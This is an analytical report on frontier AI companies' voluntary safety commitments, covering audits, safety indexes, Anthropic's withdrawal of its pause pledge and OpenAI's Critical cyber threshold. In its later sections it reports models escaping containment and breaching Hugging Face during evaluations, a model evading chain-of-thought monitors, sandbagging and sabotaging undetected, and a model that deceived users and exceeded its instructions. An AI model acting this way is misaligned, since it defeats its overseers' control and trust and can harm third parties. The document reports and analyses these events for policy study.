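| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
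| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top figure is slightly inflated because companies that don't make sound or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%, which would still be the best result. The bottom figure, for security, is uncertain, though it is the lowest either way. The paper's summary gives it as 17%, apparently because Palantir scores zero for security in the text but full marks in the detailed table.

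A company got no credit if the researchers found no public evidence, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights very well but not disclose how, because the details could help thieves. The 23% therefore measures how much security the companies disclosed, and the true level could be much higher. However, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security indicators, so complete silence wasn't necessary.

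Eight companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues reject some of their claims. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information, but the researchers looked for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Both disputes arose partly because the commitments were loosely worded.

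These scores don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mostly reflect what a company would have done anyway. King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with Responsible Care.

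### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because they required the companies to publish something by February 2025. Freshfields notes that the signatories also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they implemented the commitments. It is therefore fairer to count a missing document as a failure here than in the White House audit.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that, of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. It lists the remaining six, including the later signatories 01.AI and Minimax, as having published no safety framework.

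That puts compliance at 60% ten months after the deadline if any framework counts. Compliance falls to 45% if the framework must set thresholds, as the companies had promised, and to 30% if it must also contain conditions for halting both development and deployment, which the strongest commitment calls for.

Each company counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size. Every leading developer except xAI meets the strictest of the three tests, so the signatories with the most capable models did much better than average. But Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, and neither faced a penalty. DeepSeek and Alibaba also had no framework, but they never signed.

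### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies four times. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to assign grades from A to F. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

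The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, which is its most relevant result for thresholds. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

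The same index records that the leading companies' frameworks became more complete as American and European legal deadlines approached. The law may therefore have improved the documents in some respects while the companies weakened the promise that would burden them most. The reviewers also complained that thresholds rarely include numbers. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company has not defined who has the authority to act on them.

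An overall grade is weak evidence of whether a company respects its thresholds, because it also covers privacy, lawsuits over suicides, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

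The index also does not independently confirm the SaferAI study, since it uses indicators for frameworks and evidence from SaferAI. The two still rank some companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's text was more explicit. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall because it also counts things like research and testing.

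Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Answering can expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it disclosed that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then criticised it for leaving that period largely unassessed, although companies that gave no such explanation may have done the same or worse.

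### Whether specific promises fared better

None of these studies tests whether companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones, but the White House audit allows a rough comparison. Twelve of the 16 companies got credit for the vague commitment to "advance AI safety research", while only two got credit for the specific commitment to cover a list of named dangers in their red-teaming. The difference seems to arise mainly because a vague promise is easier to satisfy. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, so Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

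Other results don't fit this pattern. Only two companies got a passing score on the vague commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams, while companies scored best on the fairly specific one to mark sound and images. What a promise demands seems to matter more than how precisely it is worded. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Most of those that make sound or images could use a labelling standard the industry had already developed. Companies did worse on measures that bring in few customers, such as paying outsiders to find flaws.

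Specific wording helped outsiders notice when companies broke or withdrew their promises. Reviewers could object to the weaker pledges to pause and to the missing model card for Grok 4 because the companies had said clearly enough what they would do. Another of the White House commitments, to "advance privacy", is too vague to support a similar objection. But outside scrutiny did not stop xAI from releasing Grok 4 or the four leading developers from weakening their pledges.

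## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal

Anthropic's pledge was the oldest of the four that the leading developers weakened. Its changes are also the easiest to trace, because the company keeps old versions of its policy online.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards required for them. The company's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided.

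Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause" training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It called the main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints".

Anthropic also set out how a pause would begin. It would test a model every three months and each time the model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger began. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a third below the danger line. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the safeguards were in place.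 If the model was already past the danger line, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic expected to loosen its restrictions substantially only in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not use the dangers of other companies' models to excuse the same dangers in its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

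### The loosening of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it dropped the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic said it could not measure with confidence. Signs of self-replication would lead to more tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

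At the same time, Anthropic admitted to some small breaches of the 2023 rules. Its running log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists a set of evaluations that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic was probably taking its rules seriously if it reported a three-day delay, but part of its remedy was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six.

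The competitor clause was a bigger change. Williams and Freund trace it to the second version of the policy. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the clause applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote on page 13, and the summary at the front described the commitment without mentioning it.

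Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its tests for each level before it trained a model at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. By then it had named higher thresholds for weapons and AI research but had not worked out most of the safeguards for them, so the requirements likely to burden it most were still vague.

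### The protections of May 2025

Version 2.2 was strict in one respect. Anthropic had to show that a model fell well short of a threshold or else treat it as having crossed, so doubt led to more safeguards. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models might help a novice make biological or chemical weapons.

These include classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous material in users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against theft of the weights by criminal and terrorist groups. It expected 5–10% of its employees to work on the security standard. In the same month, it excluded from that standard theft by staff who could get access to systems handling the weights. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards,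 and much less from one dishonest employee.

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards. This fits Karnofsky's account of how the public goal got many departments to work together. Both accounts come from inside the company, and other developers have added similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have built its own without a threshold. But the rule probably made Anthropic act sooner and more thoroughly, and the company acted before anyone had shown that the risk was high.

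Anthropic also says it put these safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". The episode is therefore good evidence that a voluntary threshold can make a developer accept a moderate burden, but much weaker evidence about whether it could make one pause. Version 2.2 required a pause only if a model in training matched or exceeded the abilities of a model that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not yet ready. Once the security was ready, training could continue even if the protections against misuse were unfinished.

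### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Karnofsky, quoted by Williams and Freund, called the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally "the biggest change of RSP v3". The ASL-3 protections stayed in place. For more capable models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

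The table illustrates this with the threshold for automated AI research, comparing version 2.2 with version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as revised on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | None |
| Promised response | Security against non-state thieves, and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels | None |
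| Upper threshold | A year brings as much AI progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| Promised response | At least security against state-level thieves, and probably another written case | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
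| Recommended to the industry | No separate recommendation | A strong argument that states, company insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, probably including security against state-level thieves |

Anthropic's current plan is more detailed than its old promise, and some of it would be expensive. But the old promise required Anthropic to achieve a result, while the plan mostly describes work it will do. Anthropic could carry out every item in the plan and still have weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

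The upper threshold has also become harder to cross. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of progress in one year would therefore be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

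Suppose progress had never been faster than ninefold a year, and a shortage of chips would now cut it to threefold without AI. If AI keeps progress at ninefold, it has doubled the expected rate in Anthropic's sense, since two years at threefold also give ninefold. But the model has not met the test, which requires doubling the fastest earlier rate, to 81-fold a year. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend may just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch AI that improves itself faster and faster. That is a sensible thing to look for, but it means a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

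On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 2.2, failing to rule it out would have counted as crossing it. Two weeks after the statement, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

This was probably less bad than it looks. Anthropic already had the required security, and it had just published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which partly met the requirement for a written case. The more demanding requirement, security against states, applied at the upper threshold. Anthropic said it could not promise that alone, and cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes the top level of its five-level security scale as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the minimum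 in version 2.2 corresponds to RAND's fourth level. The quotation therefore does not show that the minimum was out of reach, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy contains what Anthropic calls competitor-contingent commitments. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic promises the following:

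- **When Anthropic is well ahead:** if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **When all competitors are careful:** if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it can.
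- **When a competitor has a better safeguard:** if Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

As in the race models, a company loses least by restraint when it is well ahead or when its rivals also hold back. The appendix doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects and probably the most dangerous one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under version 3.4 it will "strongly consider" doing so, which states an intention but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

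In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it was unsure of a model's abilities. Uncertainty about competitors can now also remove its obligation to delay, because Appendix A requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information. Competitors keep their best models secret, so this condition will often go unmet unless they let outsiders confirm what models they have and how they protect them.

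### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If that company stopped while others continued, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment because of a forecast.

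Anthropic's second complaint was that listing controls years in advance for models nobody had built was "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. Karnofsky also cited the pressure on staff not to say a model had crossed a threshold when that would trigger a halt.

Politics also contributed to the withdrawal. Anthropic had hoped that crossed thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and governments shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

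Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework, also says in the new policy that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged their safety arguments. It had thus concluded that an outside party needed to require its most demanding safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics call the change a broken promise. Anthropic can answer that it always said it would revise the policy, and that the 2023 text included a procedure for doing so. In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break the promise, because it withdrew the commitment openly before any model required a pause.

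The critics are still right that readers of the 2023 text had reason to expect something different. Anthropic then expected most changes to be incremental, and it specifically refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, which Anthropic justified mainly by the behaviour of rivals. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the 2023 text would have a fair complaint.

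Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but agree that the company let people think the commitment was more binding than it was. They point out that the competitor clause had already made it conditional. Before 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

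They disliked the change at first, then warmed to it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it formally and later used the competitor clause. The second option would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer that Anthropic openly dropped the promise and offered more transparency in exchange. They also credit it for keeping its existing safeguards.

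The transparency comes mainly from Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. These cover its public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones, and give its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and report whether it has met them. Williams and Freund value both but note that the company still largely assesses itself. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic, requests it. The trust got that power in April 2026. In July, Anthropic narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

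Williams and Freund's best argument against the change is that if a leading company stopped training because it thought its model was too dangerous, governments might believe it and act. A report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk while justifying the release would probably get much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the withdrawal without the added transparency. By July, the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too, although it does not show that they did so because of Anthropic.

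Anthropic had another option, which Williams and Freund do not discuss separately. It could have kept both the promise and the competitor clause, and so remained bound until a careless rival appeared. Their objection about temptation is good, but it also applies to version 3.0, which lets Anthropic justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those from rivals. The main new check is that the board and the trust must approve the report when that comparison plays a major role.

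The case suggests that voluntary thresholds can lead developers to add safeguards but are less likely to make them halt development. The ASL-3 rule led Anthropic to adopt real protections while the evidence of danger was still unclear. Pausing would have been a much greater sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to apply it. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, but its own explanation suggests that it would have been reluctant to pause while rivals carried on.

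### Pauses and calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

Later that year, on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. These measures were much narrower than the pause it had described in 2023, since other training could continue.

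The policy's thresholds do not explain the halt to the hacking tests either, since none of them concerns hacking. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under review, but version 3.0 dropped the entry. A company can evidently restrain itself over a danger for which it has set no threshold, which gives some support to the case for voluntary action but not to the case for thresholds.

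In September, Amodei tried to solve the collective action problem directly. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

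Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only if it knows enough about its competitors. The evaluators, as trusted outsiders working inside each company, could supply some of that knowledge. But Altman promised evaluators access without committing OpenAI to any particular speed. Because Meta was unconvinced, Anthropic also could not assume that every competitor would be careful.

An agreement on speed would also face a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to hold back new models could look like one. A safety motive may not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

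Anthropic's conditional promises are legally safer because the company made them alone. If several companies tailored their promises to one another's, a regulator or court might treat them as an agreement. Joint technical standards for safety tests would be easier to defend than a joint limit on the speed of development. A statute would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with each other.

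By December, the calls for a slowdown had led to more work on testing and audits than on slowing development, and Amodei had asked Congress for a law.

Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is closer to the pause in its 2023 policy than anything the company announced in August. Under the current policy, however, Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Otherwise, it can decide for itself when to resume.

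## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's promise to halt was still in force when a model reached the Critical threshold in August 2026. This is the closest case so far to a direct test of a voluntary threshold, but a security breach a few weeks earlier makes the result hard to interpret.

### The texts of 2023 and 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded the risk from each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. What it could do with the model depended on the second grade. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with one that classified each model once, by its capabilities, and then judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

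| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk at "medium" or below with safeguards on | For High and Critical models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| During development, at High | Security against theft of the model | Security controls that meet a High standard |
| During development, at Critical | No further work on capabilities unless safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
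| Critical ability to write zero-day exploits | "Across all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check tests and safeguards, as often as the Safety Advisory Group decides | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and finds it feasible |
| Competitor clause | None | Yes |

OpenAI's 2023 promise on development was already somewhat weak. The company would "only continue with capabilities-enhancing development" if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe, and it could continue safety work on the model regardless. The 2025 text is more direct about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" for them.

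A competitor clause added in 2025 lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, which showed that it could remove a threshold as well as change one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing.

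The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the Critical threshold in cybersecurity easier to cross. A model that could break into many well-defended systems would now meet the definition. The equivalent condition in 2023 covered all software, and perhaps no model will ever satisfy it. The other condition, carrying out a novel attack from a broad goal, stayed the same. Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, called the new threshold "extremely high".

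### Whether a Critical standard existed in time

The 2025 framework ends with six pages of example safeguards and security controls, all for High models. OpenAI did not finish its planned update before a model reached Critical. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it published the governance framework in May 2026.

OpenAI first published something resembling a Critical standard for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in the same post in which it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. It wrote that safeguards must prevent attackers from using the model to break into hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. It did not specify what level of performance would meet these goals. OpenAI may already have had a fuller standard internally.

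On a strict reading of its own rule, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical ability, and should not have resumed until a standard existed. Instead, it paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls, and some of Astra's training and evaluation was running on 18 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet classed the model as Critical, and that the controls it listed on 7 August were the required standard. The text partly supports this answer, because for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, it requires extra safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. A rule this open to argument is a weak constraint, even if OpenAI acted in good faith.

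### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI had applied its High threshold twice before. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Both times it added safeguards and released the system.

OpenAI had little warning that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. In 2023, it had sketched a scenario in which its staff forecast Critical cyber ability six months ahead, stopped training until they had safeguards, and had an outside auditor confirm the result if they could find a qualified one. With Astra, the company concluded on 6 August, after a few days of test results, that it could not rule out Critical ability. It said so publicly the next day but did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’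 hacking capabilities* (2026). In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

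Those results are impressive, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical classification could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the less convenient interpretation, which is mild evidence against the worry that a developer will always judge its own model to be just below the threshold.

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the broadly available version helps with defensive work such as reviewing and patching code, but refuses more advanced requests, including demonstration exploits. OpenAI gave the stronger abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work.

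### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had classed as High. On a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

That is a big improvement, but 8.5% is still about one request in twelve. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have roughly even odds of at least one success after eight tries:

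$$1 - 0.915^8 \approx 0.51$$

Real attempts are not independent, and refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers on requests and answers, looks for patterns of abuse across conversations, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% therefore shows that one layer improved, but it is little help in estimating how often an attacker would get past all of them.

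OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and added decoy targets. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs, since the true rate could still be around 3% after 100 clean runs and around 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI had also modelled the test on a known failure, so Astra could do well there and behave worse in an unfamiliar setting.

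OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports more mixed results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But it was also harder to monitor, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra can control what appears there better than Sol could. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

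OpenAI stresses that these failures occurred mainly when testers asked for them, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair point about default behaviour, but the 2025 framework also requires OpenAI's case for its safeguards to hold up against any ability a High or Critical model has to undermine them. The company now relies on the model's good behaviour as its main protection, with monitoring as a backup, so its case is weakest if Astra's good behaviour in tests is misleading.

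OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, and in August it promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. But OpenAI itself made the final judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The company's leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and may act without it, though the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

### What the threshold caused and what the Hugging Face breach caused

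Other OpenAI models, not Astra, breached Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Within weeks, OpenAI was responding to both the breach and the finding about Astra, and it often mixed the two in its announcements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named both as reasons for slowing down. Together with the post of 1 September, it gave enough detail to sort most of the measures. Several involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

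| Measure | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Pause on running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The breach |
| Largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August | Mostly the breach |
| Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Mostly the breach |
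| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The threshold |
| Strictest security tier for work on Astra and cyber models | The threshold |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Limits on advanced hacking abilities at release | The threshold, building on earlier limits for High models |

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The slowdown had also begun before the finding about Astra. Earlier in the week of 7 August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

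The reason for holding back the large run is less clear, because the run was apparently for a future version of Astra and so also came under the strictest security tier. But OpenAI said it had held such runs back to set higher standards for the training environment, where the breach had exposed weaknesses. It restarted the run four days before it publicly declared Astra Critical. If the threshold had been the main obstacle, one would expect OpenAI to have settled whether Astra was Critical before restarting the run.

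So the biggest interruptions to training came from an accident. OpenAI disputes that it was only reacting, and Axios reports that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable. OpenAI may well have made some of the changes eventually without the breach, but the breach at least determined their timing.

The breach also exposed a gap in the thresholds. The models involved were below Critical, and the rule for High cyber models required safeguards against misbehaviour only before large-scale internal deployment, a term that does not clearly cover tests. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It had not applied its monitoring to all research runs that used tools.

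The threshold also had practical effects. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Most of that computing was due to the breach, but because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to every internal use of the model with tools and, at release, to customers' tool use. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. These are the clearest examples of burdens that OpenAI accepted because a model had come close to a published threshold.

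### The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training got around a network restriction and reached the internet. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that OpenAI attributed the wider pause to this event in its incident report, and that the company's kill switch had failed. The Chinese technology site IT之家, describing OpenAI's November safety statement in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

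The monitoring worked better than the kill switch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July breach through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test, but the result is some evidence that the money went into protections that work.

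No capability threshold triggered the 11-day halt or explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it deceived users and exceeded its instructions. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, and a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier for OpenAI than stopping a whole generation of products. By early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page linked to an announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol and a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, but the newest Astra model it listed was still GPT-6 Astra.

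OpenAI had apparently still not replaced the Preparedness Framework by December. None of the safety publications it listed between 7 October and 9 November was a new version. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify this. According to IT之家, OpenAI said in its safety statement of 18 November that the new process slows releases.

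Such a rule would apply to every frontier run, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. It would avoid the problem that arose in July, when models below Critical caused the damage. But OpenAI would still decide whether its own documentation was good enough.

### Two readings of the four weeks

On a favourable reading, the threshold did what its supporters hoped. OpenAI announced an unwelcome result within a day, when it had only a suspicion. It then restricted work on its most valuable model, spent heavily on security and monitoring, and withheld abilities that some customers would have paid for. Meanwhile, at least one competitor was accelerating, to judge by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cybersecurity capabilities. By contrast,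 when Anthropic was finding it hard in February to rule out that a threshold had been reached, it removed the threshold.

A sceptic would point out that OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and interpreted them. It published the standard for Critical safeguards at the same time as it announced that Astra had met it, and put the product on sale two days later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. But according to the critique of that revision, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse, and the announcement of 1 September did not settle this.

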